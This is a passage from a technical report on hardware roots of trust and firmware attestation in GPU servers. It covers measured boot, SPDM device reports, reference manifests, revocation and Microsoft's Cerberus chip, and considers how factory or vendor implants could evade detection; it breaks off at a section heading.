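# Hardware roots of trust in GPUs, network cards and BMCs, and what they reveal about factory and vendor implants

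## Why measured boot misses the firmware inside GPUs, network cards and BMCs

A hardware root of trust is the part of a computer that its owner has to trust unchecked, because the checking of everything else starts there. In a server, it is usually a small chip, or a block of circuits inside a larger chip, that verifies or records firmware before that firmware runs. Firmware is software stored in a hardware part that controls how the part works, below any operating system. Hostile firmware survives a reinstall of the operating system and runs beneath the security tools on it, which makes firmware a good place for an implant, meaning hidden hostile code or circuitry in a device.

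Measured boot, the established way to find out what code a server started with, was developed around the main processor and records little about the firmware in other parts. Early work dealt only with the BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processor. In a draft of the *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* for the US standards institute NIST, Regenscheid (2017) pointed out that a system may also contain "tens or hundreds of microcontrollers" with their own programmable firmware. The draft counts network controllers, graphics processors and service processors among the highly privileged parts, and AI servers contain many of these.

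### The computers inside a GPU server

For the DGX B300, a current server of this kind, NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 components with their own firmware versions, including parts made by Broadcom, Intel, Delta and Micron. Several entries each cover many chips. NVIDIA's *Appendix* on node configurations lists eight GPUs and eight ConnectX-8 network cards on the baseboard of each HGX B300, a server of the same hardware generation.

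| Part with its own firmware | Role | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| System firmware (SBIOS) | Starts the main processor | Everything the main processor can reach |
| GPUs | Computation | Their own memory, with models and data; host memory over PCIe |
| NVSwitch chips | Links between GPUs | Data that the GPUs exchange |
| ConnectX-8 and Intel network cards | Networking | The traffic they carry; host memory over PCIe |
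| BlueField-3 card | Networking, with a separate operating system | The traffic it carries; host memory over PCIe |
| Host BMC | Remote administration | Power, reset and firmware updates; a management network |
| HMC | Management of the GPU tray | Firmware and sensors on that tray |
| PCIe switches | Links between the main processor and cards | Data in transit on those links |
| Solid-state drives | Storage | Stored data; host memory over PCIe |
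| CPLDs and FPGA (programmable logic chips) | Board control | Power and reset signals, and some buses between chips |
| Power supplies | Power conversion | The server's electricity |
| TPM and ERoT chips | Security functions | Boot records, keys and the firmware under their guard |

The PCIe bus connects cards to the host (the main processor, its memory and its operating system) and lets them read and write the host's memory directly. Main processors contain a unit that can restrict each device to assigned addresses, but this protection depends on how the host's software configures it. According to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide to the open-source code behind much system firmware, the firmware must record an event when this kind of protection is disabled.

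The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server board that administers the machine even when the main processor is off. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* explains how to update the server's components through the BMC's network interface, without the host's operating system, and gives the BMC commands for power-cycling the chassis. Someone who controls the BMC can therefore stop the host, replace component firmware with any image that passes the signature checks, and start the host again. The BlueField-3 card is almost a second server in the same box. NVIDIA's documentation describes a BMC on the card, with its own network address, and a command that installs the card's operating system.

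In this report, a peripheral is any part of the server, other than the main processor, that runs its own firmware. GPUs, network cards and BMCs are the peripherals that matter most.

### Secure boot and measured boot

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, commonly 256 bits long. Any change to the file changes the number, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same number. To sign a file digitally, the holder of a private key uses it to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder signed exactly that file. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company or device. Each certificate in a chain is signed with the key named in the one before it, and the chain starts from a key that the checker already trusts.

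Under secure boot, a device refuses to run code that lacks a valid signature, normally one from the vendor, the company that designs the device and signs its firmware. Under measured boot, each piece of startup code measures the next piece before handing over control. A measurement is a hash of code or settings, or a recorded value such as a version number. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains that when something is wrong, secure boot halts the machine, while measured boot carries on and leaves a record. Measured boot does not by itself keep malicious firmware or hardware from gaining control, as *TPMSpy* (2026) states, so somebody has to read the record and act on it.

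On most servers the record sits in a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a security chip that typically has 24 special registers. No command writes a chosen value into the registers that hold the boot record. They return to their starting values when the host resets, and between resets the only operation that changes them is "extend", which TianoCore gives in this form:

new register = hash(old register ‖ measurement)

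The bars mean that the two values stand end to end, and the measurement is itself the hash of the code or data. Suppose that the startup code measures module A, runs it, and that module A then measures module B. With a register that starts at R₀, all zeros, the two steps are:

R₁ = hash(R₀ ‖ hash(A))

R₂ = hash(R₁ ‖ hash(B))

If an attacker replaces A with A′, the startup code hashes A′ before running it, so the register already holds a different value, R₁′, when A′ starts. A′ can then extend the register with any value, including the correct hash of B. But to get back to R₂, it would need a value x for which hash(R₁′ ‖ x) equals R₂, and finding one is infeasible for a sound hash function. The order of the steps also matters, since measuring B before A gives a different final value. These guarantees depend on the startup code, which is the root of trust for the measurements because nothing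 earlier measures it.

To report the result, the TPM signs the registers together with a random number that has just been chosen by the verifier, the party that checks the report. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report. The verifier compares the registers with reference values, the measurements it expects from good firmware. *Peacock* (2026) describes a further check that the signing key belongs to the TPM named in the certificate. A signed report of measurements that another party can check in this way is called an attestation.

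### What the host's record leaves out

Measured boot works because each stage can read the next piece of code before running it. A network card's own processor typically reads firmware from storage on the card and runs it, so the main processor never handles that firmware and cannot hash it. Whether anything verifies firmware in a device's internal storage depends on the device's policy, according to *Device Firmware Boot*, a guide to firmware security. Some devices instead keep their firmware in the same flash chip as the system firmware, and the host loads it into the device, according to the companion chapter *Platform Firmware Resiliency*. The host could measure that firmware as it does its own.

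The host's log may well still contain an entry for the network card, which is easy to mistake for a measurement of the card's own firmware. Many cards carry a small driver, often called an option ROM, that the main processor runs during startup. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), the industry standard for what goes into which TPM register, requires these drivers to be measured into register 2. The hash in that register covers the drivers but not the program that the card's own processor runs, so an attacker who changes only that program leaves the hash unchanged.

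The rules are weaker for the device's own firmware. If an add-in device supports SPDM, a protocol by which a device proves its identity and reports measurements, the host firmware "should" collect those measurements and extend them into the TPM. This is only a recommendation, though the specification states that a future revision may make it mandatory. Trusted Computing Group still lists this version, from December 2023, as the latest. A host that follows the recommendation records measurements of the device's firmware, but it copies the values the device reports and does not hash the firmware itself.

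The Trusted Computing Group's specification classes a server's BMC separately, as a "non-host platform", and requires the host firmware to try to detect it and record facts such as its type and version. If only the host firmware can update the BMC's code, the specification recommends measuring that code but doesn't require it. If others can update it, as on the DGX B300, the specification lists the measurement as mandatory but begins the next sentence with "If measured", so it is unclear whether measurement is required. The specification also forbids a non-host platform from preventing the machine's true state from being recorded, but this rule only constrains honest BMC makers, because it provides no way to detect a hostile BMC.

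Some peripherals also accept new firmware while the operating system is running. According to the specification, the values in registers 2 and 3 then stay out of date until the next boot. On the DGX B300, an administrator activates new BMC firmware by resetting only the BMC. The TPM's boot registers return to their starting values only when the host resets, so a host that kept running during the update would keep reporting the same values as before.

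Even a complete record is useful only if the verifier has reference values to compare it with. NVIDIA's guide to device attestation provides one for register 0, which covers the platform maker's own firmware, but none for register 2, which covers code from add-in cards and varies with the cards an owner has fitted. Operators can instead use a machine's first measurements as the reference, as they do in NICo, NVIDIA's system for managing hosts that pass from tenant to tenant. In NVIDIA's *measured boot attestation*, they assume that the machine arrives uncompromised. This method catches later changes, but an implant added at the factory becomes part of the reference if the host measures its code.

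The host cannot see a peripheral's firmware, so the peripheral must measure its own. Recent NVIDIA GPUs do this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes a report of 64 measurement records that the GPU signs with its own key.

### The duties that NIST sets

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Special Publication 800-193, Regenscheid, 2018) apply to the individual devices in a machine as well as to the system firmware. They set three duties. Protection keeps firmware and critical data intact, chiefly by checking that each update is authentic. Detection identifies corrupted firmware or data. Recovery restores both to a sound state, either after corruption is detected or when an administrator orders it. Each duty needs a root of trust, and the three roots may share one chip or be spread across several.

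Secure boot and measured boot help with detection but not recovery. The guidelines address unauthorised changes, and the usual proof of authorisation is the vendor's signature, so hostile code signed by the vendor counts as authorised.

### Six cases

"Implant" covers attacks that have little in common technically, so a mechanism that detects one may miss another. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware, says in its attestation document that products need protection during design, development, manufacture, testing, shipping, provisioning, installation and operation. The people with access change from stage to stage. Six cases cover the range of these attacks.

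1. Firmware altered without a valid signature. The attacker rewrites the contents of a flash chip and has no signing key. A worker at the assembly plant could do it, or someone who intercepts the shipment, at any point between the first programming of the chip and delivery. An administrator with hostile intent could do it later. Microsoft names manufacturing, assembly and transit, along with malicious insiders, among the threats that its Cerberus chip helps to defend against.

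2. An old signed version with a known hole. The signature is genuine, so the attacker needs no key, only a copy of a superseded release and a device that will accept it. The same people can do this at the same stages, once the vendor has released the faulty version. Release 26.08.1 for the DGX B300 includes security updates for the GPU tray, which makes the firmware it replaced a candidate. No attacker is necessary either, because stock can sit in a warehouse while fixes come out, and NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) observes that owners may rarely or never update a device's firmware during its life.

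3. A counterfeit or substituted device. The whole part is wrong: a copy by another maker, a used unit with a new label, or a genuine unit exchanged for a different genuine unit. Factories, distributors, repair shops and carriers all have the opportunity, from manufacture to delivery. NIST's practice guide on the integrity of computing devices has the buyer check the delivered machine's attributes against a record that comes from its source.

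4. A vendor-signed implant. The hostile code is inside firmware that carries the vendor's valid signature. The vendor could put it there by choice or under pressure from a government. So could an employee who can change the source code, or an intruder who reaches the build system or the signing key. The insertion happens during development or at signing, and the result reaches the customer in a new device or as an ordinary update.

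5. A silicon implant. This one is in the chip's circuits or in its ROM, the permanent boot code that no update can change. The vendor's designers could add it, as could a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks or the foundry that fabricates the chip. It goes in at design or fabrication, before any firmware exists on the device to measure.

6. An extra component added to the board. A small chip on a connection between two legitimate parts can read or change what passes. The board's designer, the assembly plant or an interceptor in transit could add it, and so could a technician in the data centre. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft for public review, considers such a device on the bus between a processor and its TPM. The device drops the true measurements and feeds the TPM false ones. The draft calls it reasonable to assume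 that motivated adversaries will get physical access somewhere in a complex supply chain.

Altered firmware can sometimes have the same consequences for the owner as an added component. According to the same draft, some boards already have a programmable logic chip between the processor and the TPM, so an attacker who reprograms that chip remotely gains the position an added component would have.

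### Where to put the root of trust

Engineers disagree about which part of the server should check firmware and how far to trust the result. Microsoft's Cerberus is based on the view that a separate chip, controlled by the organisation that owns and runs the server, should guard the firmware of the host, the BMC and the other peripherals. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open design for a block of circuits that chipmakers build into their products, puts the root of trust inside each chip, on the grounds that a moderately skilled attacker with physical access can get round a separate one. A more sceptical view is that no device can rule out an implant by its own vendor, because the vendor designed the device, signed its firmware and determined what it will report.

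An operator can adopt more than one of these approaches at once. The Open Compute Project's security architecture gives the server one main root of trust and each component its own, and the CHIPS Alliance lets Caliptra leave update and recovery to a separate chip on the board. An operator who installs both can still ask for evidence about the vendor from a source other than the vendor's device.

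## How a device reports its firmware and how the report is judged

Peripherals report their own measurements through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol from DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computers. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines messages between a requester and a responder. In an AI server, the responder is typically a GPU or a network card.

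### Who asks, and over which links

SPDM messages travel inside other protocols. A BMC usually reaches the peripherals over MCTP (Management Component Transport Protocol), which runs over two-wire buses such as I2C and over PCIe. Software on the main processor can instead use PCIe's Data Object Exchange (DOE), writing a request to a mailbox in the device's configuration registers and reading the reply from it. DMTF's reference implementation, *libspdm*, also supports storage links and TCP.

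The requester can be the BMC, the host or a guest virtual machine. A BMC can request a report from a network card without help from the host's operating system, which suits an operator who does not trust the host. The host can request a report to check a card before letting it read and write memory. In confidential computing, the main processor shields a tenant's virtual machine from the host, and the GPU driver inside that virtual machine requests the GPU's report. The tenant then does not have to rely on the host to find out what the GPU runs.

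Open-source support for the BMC and the host as requesters was still incomplete in early 2026. In February, Linux developers were discussing a third draft of their SPDM code. One patch in the series, *rspdm: Multicast received signatures via netlink* (2026), passes the certificate chain and the record of the exchange to ordinary programs, which could then repeat the signature check themselves. In April, Beihl (2026) of Microsoft reported on OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, in *SPDM attestation E2E findings from Renode testing*. On a simulated board, none of the 13 end-to-end SPDM tests passed at first, but after six patches and with some tests added, all 17 passed.

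### The exchange, message by message

| Request | What the device returns |
|---|---|
| GET_VERSION | The SPDM versions it supports |
| GET_CAPABILITIES | Its optional features, such as signed measurements, and its time limits |
| NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | The hash and signature algorithms it picks from those on offer |
| GET_DIGESTS | Hashes of its stored certificate chains |
| GET_CERTIFICATE | A whole certificate chain |
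| CHALLENGE | A signature that proves it holds the private key |
| GET_MEASUREMENTS | Measurements, with a signature if the requester wants one |

In the first three exchanges, the two sides agree on how they will communicate. An attacker on the link could edit these messages to push them towards an old version or a weak algorithm. The device's later signatures also cover these messages, so such an edit would make the signature check fail.

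Next, the requester finds out which key the device claims as its own. A device has up to eight slots for certificate chains. Slot 0 holds the default chain, and a server maker or an operator may fill others. Chains can be long and the links slow, so the requester first requests their hashes with GET_DIGESTS. If a hash matches one from an earlier exchange, the requester can skip the download. Otherwise it fetches the chain with GET_CERTIFICATE and checks each certificate up to a root it already trusts.

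Anyone can copy a certificate, so the device must also show that it holds the matching private key. The CHALLENGE request contains a nonce, a fresh 32-byte random number that prevents replay, as in a TPM's report. The device signs the transcript, which is all the messages so far joined end to end, including its own reply up to the signature. The requester then checks the signature against its own copy of the transcript.

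The device adds its own nonce because a requester who could choose every byte that the device signs might obtain a signature on something misleading. Since version 1.2, each signature has also covered a text label stating its purpose, so nobody can pass off a signature from a CHALLENGE as a signature on measurements.

GET_MEASUREMENTS can ask how many measurements exist, or request one of them or all of them. If the requester wants a signature, it includes a fresh nonce, and the device computes:

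L = negotiation messages ‖ measurement request ‖ measurement response without its signature

signature = sign(private key, "measurements signing", L)

L doesn't include the certificates, which is one reason DMTF recommends completing a CHALLENGE first. Signing takes time, so a requester may also collect measurements over several requests and ask for a signature only on the last. Any other SPDM message sent between those requests clears L, so the signature doesn't cover the earlier measurements. The specification therefore advises requesters not to use any measurement until they have verified the signature. Some devices can report measurements but cannot sign them. Outside a protected session, an attacker on the link could replace these unsigned measurements with any values.

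### A worked example

This example uses small, made-up numbers to show what the checks catch. The hash of a list of bytes starts at 0, and each byte b changes it to the last two digits of 7 × hash + b. With a real hash function, it is far harder to find different bytes that give the same hash.

A device's firmware consists of the bytes 12, 40, 33 and 8. Hashing them produces the running values 12, 24, 1 and 15. The last value, 15, is the measurement, and the vendor publishes it as the reference value. If someone changes the second byte from 40 to 41, the running values become 12, 25, 8 and 64, so the measurement becomes 64.

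The verifier picks the nonce 52. The transcript consists of 14 (for SPDM version 1.4), 52, 1 (the number of the measurement), the measurement, and 27 (the device's nonce). It hashes to 31 with the good firmware (14, 52, 1, 15, 27) and to 74 with the altered firmware (14, 52, 1, 64, 27).

To sign, the device uses a tiny version of RSA, a common signature algorithm. It raises the hash to the power 103, its private exponent, divides by 143 and keeps the remainder. A hash of 74 gives the signature 61, and a hash of 31 gives 47. Anyone can reverse this with the public exponent, 7. For example, dividing 61⁷ by 143 leaves a remainder of 74.

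| Situation | Measurement received | Signature received | Hash recovered from signature | Verifier's own hash | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good firmware | 15 | 47 | 31 | 31 | Accept |
| Altered firmware | 64 | 61 | 74 | 74 | Signature valid, but 64 differs from 15 |
| Altered firmware, attacker on the link changes 64 to 15 | 15 | 61 | 74 | 31 | Signature check fails |
| Old good report replayed against a new nonce, 60 | 15 | 47 | 31 | 75 | Signature check fails |

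If nobody interferes with the report, it passes the signature check even when the firmware has been altered, because the device signed the value 64. Only comparing that value with the reference value reveals the change. The signature matters when someone on the link tries to hide the value by editing the new report or sending an old one.

### What the measurements contain

A device delivers its measurements in numbered blocks, each with a type. The specification defines these types:

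| Type of block | Content |
|---|---|
| Permanent boot code | The ROM |
| Mutable firmware | Code that an update can replace |
| Hardware configuration | Settings such as those fixed by pins on the chip |
| Firmware configuration | Settings such as a configurable security policy |
| Firmware version | The version number itself |
| Security version | A number that vendors typically raise when they fix a serious hole |
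| Device mode | Whether the device is in normal, recovery, repair or debug mode |
| Hash-extend value | A running hash like the one in a TPM register |
| Manifest | A description of the other blocks, or a collection of measurements |
| Informational | Data with no bearing on security, such as boot progress |

A hash of the firmware shows whether it matches a particular image. The security version helps the verifier reject old signed firmware with a known vulnerability, because it can set a minimum version instead of listing every bad image. The device-mode block can also record whether anyone has switched on invasive debugging since the device left manufacturing. Invasive debugging may let a person change firmware or read keys, and the specification warns against trusting a device while it is in that mode.

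SPDM fixes the format of these blocks but not how much they cover. For block numbers 1 to 239, DMTF sets no requirements on the scope, type or format of their contents. Two vendors can use the same number for different things, and a vendor can comply while leaving some of a device's firmware unmeasured. Products differ widely in what they report.

The nonce shows that the signature is new, but the measurements it covers may be older. Some devices measure their firmware only when they start, then return the stored values. The requester can use GET_CAPABILITIES to find out whether a device can take fresh measurements. If the device cannot, the requester has to reset it to get them. Version 1.3 also added notifications, including one for a changed measurement. These notifications could help with peripherals that accept new firmware while the host keeps running, if the device supports them and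 the requester subscribes.

### Secure sessions

The messages described so far can travel unencrypted. For privacy, or to protect later traffic, the two sides can set up a secure session. The requester sends a temporary public value in the KEY_EXCHANGE message, and the device answers with its own value and a signature over the transcript. Both sides use these values to compute a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot compute, and derive encryption keys from it. The FINISH message confirms that both sides saw the same exchange. If the two sides already share a secret, they can do without certificates and use PSK_EXCHANGE and PSK_FINISH instead (PSK stands for "pre-shared key").

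A session also links a report to the data sent after it. A signed report on its own describes a device at one moment, and somebody could swap the device a minute later. If the requester asks for measurements and then sends its data in the same session, a replacement device cannot read the data without the session keys, which a restart typically erases. The device's firmware may also change during a session, so when the requester opens the session, it can specify that a completed update should end it.

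### Versions of the standard

DMTF published version 1.0.0 in October 2019. Version 1.1.0, in July 2020, added sessions and mutual authentication, in which the device also checks the identity of the system querying it. Version 1.2.0, in November 2021, added the device-mode block and support for certificates that a device issues to itself for keys that may depend on its firmware. Version 1.3.0 followed in April 2023. Version 1.4.0, in May 2025, added signature and key-exchange algorithms designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

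SPDM became an international standard in February 2026, when ISO/IEC published *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (ISO/IEC 25706:2026). According to DMTF, the standard adopts SPDM version 1.3.1. A buyer who requires only "ISO/IEC 25706" therefore does not get the quantum-resistant algorithms of version 1.4.0.

### How long the exchange takes

In *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023) timed each message of the protocol on a simple virtual device. Start-up with certificates took about 66 milliseconds. At that speed, a requester would need about one second to query the 16 GPUs and network cards of an HGX B300 one after another, though it may query several at once. Because the study emulated its devices in software, the figure is only a rough guide to real chips and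 slow management buses.

Encrypting all of a device's traffic can add far more overhead. The researchers also built a virtual hard drive that used SPDM sessions. Mixed random reads and writes ran about as fast as on an unprotected drive, but long sequential transfers slowed down by orders of magnitude because encryption became the bottleneck. An operator who wants only signed measurements avoids this slowdown.

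### What formal analysis found

Cremers, Dax and Naska produced the first formal models of SPDM. Their 2023 paper, *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, covers the three modes of version 1.2.1 and notes that the specification and the open-source libraries were public but came with no significant security analysis. In this kind of work, researchers write the protocol as precise rules and state the properties it should have, such as the secrecy of session keys. A program, in this case the Tamarin prover, then searches for any sequence of steps by which an attacker who controls the link could violate a property. If no such sequence exists, the program may be able to prove it.

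The same researchers found a serious flaw when they modelled the modes of SPDM 1.2 together in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024). Some devices accept both certificate-based sessions and pre-shared-key sessions. An attacker who didn't know the pre-shared key could open a certificate-based session with KEY_EXCHANGE and finish the handshake with PSK_FINISH, a message from the pre-shared-key mode. The device then treated the attacker as having proved knowledge of the key. The attack worked against DMTF's reference library, and DMTF registered the flaw as a critical vulnerability with a severity score of 9 out of 10.

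The researchers proposed a fix and proved that the corrected protocol has no attacks of this kind across its modes. DMTF adopted the fix in the library and the standard. The change log for version 1.3.0 lists a different starting value for deriving pre-shared-key session keys, which keeps the two modes' keys separate.

The flaw let an attacker pose as an authorised requester. It did not expose the device's signing key, so it gave no way to forge signed measurements. The proofs assume that the cryptography is sound and that honest parties follow the protocol, so they cannot show that a device measures its firmware correctly.

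### What a valid signature proves

If the signature on a report is valid and the certificate chain leads to a root the verifier trusts, then a holder of the certified private key signed the messages after the verifier chose its nonce, and nobody altered them in transit.

To conclude that a particular device runs the reported firmware, the verifier needs two more assumptions. The private key must never have left the device, and the code that measures and signs must work as the vendor describes. Even then, the device may be in a different server, because an attacker can relay the messages between the two. The verifier still has to decide:

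- whether the issuer has withdrawn any certificate in the chain;
- whether each measurement matches an acceptable reference value;
- whether the blocks cover enough of the device's firmware;
- whether the security version and the device mode are acceptable;
- whether measurements from the last restart are recent enough;
- what should happen to a device that fails.

SPDM does not settle these questions. The specification provides information for enforcing a security policy but does not make the individual policy decisions, according to *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*, the page on the ISO/IEC documents from BSI, the British standards body.

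### Who judges the report

The usual vocabulary for this judgement comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Birkholz, Thaler, Richardson and colleagues (2023) set it out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334. They call the signed report "evidence" and divide the work among several roles:

| Role | Task | Typical holder in an AI data centre |
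|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The GPU or network card |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence against a policy | The operator's software, or an outside service |
| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | A job scheduler, or a tenant about to load a model |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester, for example by certifying its key | The vendor |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The vendor |

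One organisation can hold several roles. The vendor commonly certifies the device's key and also supplies the values by which others judge its firmware.

The SPDM requester and the verifier can be different machines. A BMC may fetch a report and pass it to a central server that judges reports from the whole data centre. If the central server picks the nonce and checks the signature itself, a hostile BMC can block the report but cannot change it. If the BMC picks the nonce, checks the report and forwards only a "pass", the operator has to trust the BMC as well as the device.

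RFC 9334 describes two ways to get the verifier's verdict to a relying party. In the "passport" model, the attester obtains a signed verdict from the verifier and shows it to any relying party. In the "background-check" model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the verdict. The passport model saves work when many tenants want to check the same GPU, but the verdict may be out of date by the time it is used. The background-check model lets each relying party require new evidence, but the verifier must be available for every check.

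### Reference manifests

A reference manifest is a signed file in which a reference value provider lists the measurements of good firmware. The IETF's format for these files, CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest), uses a compact binary encoding. With a common format, the verifier doesn't need separate software for each vendor's files.

The core of a CoRIM file is a set of statements that link an environment to its expected measurements. The environment identifies what the statement applies to, for example by vendor and device model. A measurement may be a hash, a version or a security version, and the file can give the security version as a minimum. The file can also carry endorsements, which are facts the device does not report about itself, such as a product certification. Other statements can list a device's keys.

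For each report, the verifier checks the manifest's signature, finds the expected values for that model of device, and compares them with the reported values block by block. In the worked example, the manifest would list 15 for block 1, so a reported value of 64 would not match. A mismatch does not by itself prove an attack, because the vendor may have released new firmware for which the verifier has no manifest yet, or an operator may have changed a setting that the device measures.

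Some values in a device's report may legitimately differ from one machine to another, so the verifier's policy must also cover blocks that have no reference value. Rejecting all such blocks would make healthy devices fail, but ignoring them all may let an attacker hide changes there.

### Revocation

An issuer revokes a certificate when it no longer vouches for the key, for instance because a thief has copied it. Revocation is important for hardware because device certificates rarely expire. DMTF recommends that the device's own certificate in slot 0 expire at the end of 9999. A stolen key would therefore remain acceptable for the life of the device unless the issuer revoked its certificate and the verifier checked for revocation.

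A verifier can check whether a certificate has been revoked in two common ways. It can consult a certificate revocation list, which is a signed file of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, normally with a date by which the issuer will publish the next list. It can also use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask the issuer's server about one certificate and receive a signed answer.

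The verifier should check the certificates behind the reference manifests as well as those behind the device's key. Someone who stole the manifest-signing key could publish a manifest that lists hostile firmware as good, and the report from a device running that firmware would match it.

### Judging reports without an internet connection

SPDM itself needs no internet connection, since the requester and the device are usually in the same server. The supporting services are often online. NVIDIA, for example, distributes reference manifests for its GPUs through one web service and answers OCSP queries through another. An air-gapped site, which has no connection to outside networks, has to run its own verifier and bring in:

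- the vendors' root certificates, checked through a separate channel;
- reference manifests for every firmware version and model in use, with the certificates needed to check their signatures;
- revocation lists or stored OCSP answers for devices and manifests;
- security notices that show which firmware versions the site should stop accepting;
- updates to the verifier software.

The site also needs a reliable clock, because certificates, revocation lists and OCSP responses all carry dates. An attacker who can set the clock back can make an outdated revocation list look current.

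Most of these files are signed, so the person who carries them cannot change a manifest or a revocation list unnoticed. The carrier could still leave out the newest files. The old ones have valid signatures, so the verifier can detect the omission only once one of them has passed its stated date. An online verifier can put a nonce in its OCSP query to make sure that the answer is new, but a stored answer cannot contain a nonce that the verifier picks later.

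The site must therefore decide how old its revocation data can be. If it imports new lists every 30 days, it may accept a revoked certificate for about 30 days after the vendor publishes the revocation. A shorter limit reduces this gap, but healthy servers may then fail their checks whenever a delivery is late. Staff also need to import the manifest for new firmware before installing it, or the verifier will not recognise the measurements that updated devices report.

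## The view that a separate chip under the operator's control should guard firmware

Under ordinary secure boot, each part of a server runs only firmware signed by that part's vendor, so the operator depends on every vendor's signing key. Project Cerberus, which Microsoft announced in November 2017, adds a chip to the motherboard that applies the operator's rules instead. The chip, a microcontroller, sits between a processor and the flash memory that stores the processor's firmware, and it can keep the processor from starting unless the firmware matches an approved list. Microsoft contributed the specifications to the Open Compute Project, and the source code first came out in March 2020, according to the project's code repository (Project Cerberus, 2020).

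### Why an operator would want its own chip

Intel's Boot Guard, a form of secure boot built into the processor platform, is an example of what the operator wants to escape. *Securing the Boot Process* (Frazelle, 2020) explains that the server's manufacturer burns a public key into one-time fuses, and from then on the machine accepts only firmware signed with the matching private key. Only Intel or the manufacturer has that key, and nobody can switch the check off, so the board won't start if its owner installs open-source firmware.

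With an outside chip, the vendor's signature is no longer enough. Open Compute Project's *OCP Security announces version 1.0 specs for root of trust* lets the system owner set a policy for which firmware signers are valid. Cerberus goes further by checking firmware against a list of allowed versions. If a release has a vulnerability, the operator can remove it from the list, and the chip will reject it even though the vendor's signature is still valid.

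The operator can also control the identity of the chip that checks the firmware. Every Cerberus chip in Azure has its own key, with a certificate chain that ends at a Microsoft certificate authority. Microsoft can therefore recognise its own chips without relying on a certificate from the maker of the processor or the network card.

The design doesn't depend on the make of processor and, according to Project Cerberus, covers devices "with or without intrinsic secure boot capabilities". An operator with servers from several manufacturers can apply the same rules to all of them, even those whose BMC has no secure boot of its own.

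Changing the chip has also become easier. The Open Compute Project's DC-SCM (Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module) moves the BMC and the security hardware off the motherboard onto a separate card. Cloudflare (2023), which designed such a card with Lenovo, noted that this lets people develop management and security hardware independently of the server's architecture. OpenPRoT, a project to write open firmware for platform roots of trust, aims to standardise a connector on the card for the root of trust itself.

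Microsoft is an unusual operator, though, because it designed the chip and runs the certificate authority. A smaller company would have to buy the chip and depend on its supplier's factory and firmware. It could at least choose a supplier with no stake in the processor or the GPU.

### How the chip controls the flash

Server processors and BMCs commonly load their firmware from flash memory over SPI (Serial Peripheral Interface), a simple bus of a few wires. The processor sends a command, such as read, write or erase, along with an address in the flash. Cerberus sits on those wires, so the commands pass through it before reaching the flash.

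The *Project Cerberus* specification (Weimer and Hamdy, 2021) gives three ways for the Cerberus chip to handle a processor whose firmware it checks. The chip can hold the processor in reset during the check. It can leave the processor running but cut off from its flash, then reset it afterwards. Or it can just notify the processor that it will check the firmware at the next reset, which suits hardware whose reset line the chip does not control directly.

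The check uses a signed manifest for that flash. Cerberus reads a version string from a fixed address, finds that version in the manifest, hashes the flash regions listed in that entry and compares the results with the listed hashes. The check fails if the version is missing from the manifest or if the hashes do not match.

While the server runs, Cerberus can block commands as well as watch them. Weimer and Hamdy describe two "filtered bypass" settings in which the chip still blocks some unwanted commands when its other protection is off. The manifest also lists the regions where the processor is allowed to store changing data, such as settings and logs. A filter with that list can allow an ordinary write to the log and refuse a write over the boot code.

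A guide to firmware security, in a chapter also called *Project Cerberus*, divides the flash into an active area, a recovery area and a staging area. New firmware goes to the staging area first, and Cerberus verifies the image in each area. Weimer and Hamdy's procedure is stricter after an update than at an ordinary start. The chip hashes every image on the flash, then checks that the unused space contains only a fixed filler value, so that an attacker can't leave a program there for later.

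On an ordinary boot, the chip doesn't search unused space or check images that the manifest marks for checking only after updates. An already verified image loads those images and is supposed to check them. This saves time at every boot, but it relies on the firmware that the chip is guarding to do some of the checking.

Regions that hold settings and logs are harder to protect because their contents change, so no fixed hash can cover them. If authentication fails, the manifest determines whether Cerberus leaves such a region alone, restores it from a backup or erases it. Hostile settings that exploit a bug in genuine firmware could pass the check, since every hash would still match.

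### The manifests

Three kinds of manifest hold the operator's decisions:

| Manifest | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Firmware Manifest | Permitted firmware versions for one protected flash, with their hashes | Checking firmware that Cerberus can read itself |
| Platform Configuration Data | The parts of this server, how to reach them, and what to do when one fails | Applying the operator's policy |
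| Component Firmware Manifest | Acceptable measurements and trusted root certificates for each type of part | Judging reports from parts with their own root of trust |

Each manifest has a version number that may only go up, to stop an attacker from restoring an old manifest that still permits a faulty release. It also names its platform type, which the chip checks before replacing a manifest, so a valid manifest for one server model can't replace another model's.

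The chip has little memory, so the manifests normally stay on external flash. A table of contents with 255 entries and 255 long hashes would alone take up about 18 kilobytes. In the design for the smallest chips, Cerberus verifies the manifest once and keeps only a hash of the table. Whenever it needs an entry, it rereads the table, hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash, then does the same for the entry's data. An attacker therefore gains nothing by swapping the flash contents after the first check. The processor that Cerberus guards usually doesn't recheck what it reads from flash in this way, which matters for the objection below.

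### One altered BMC image, from power-on to recovery

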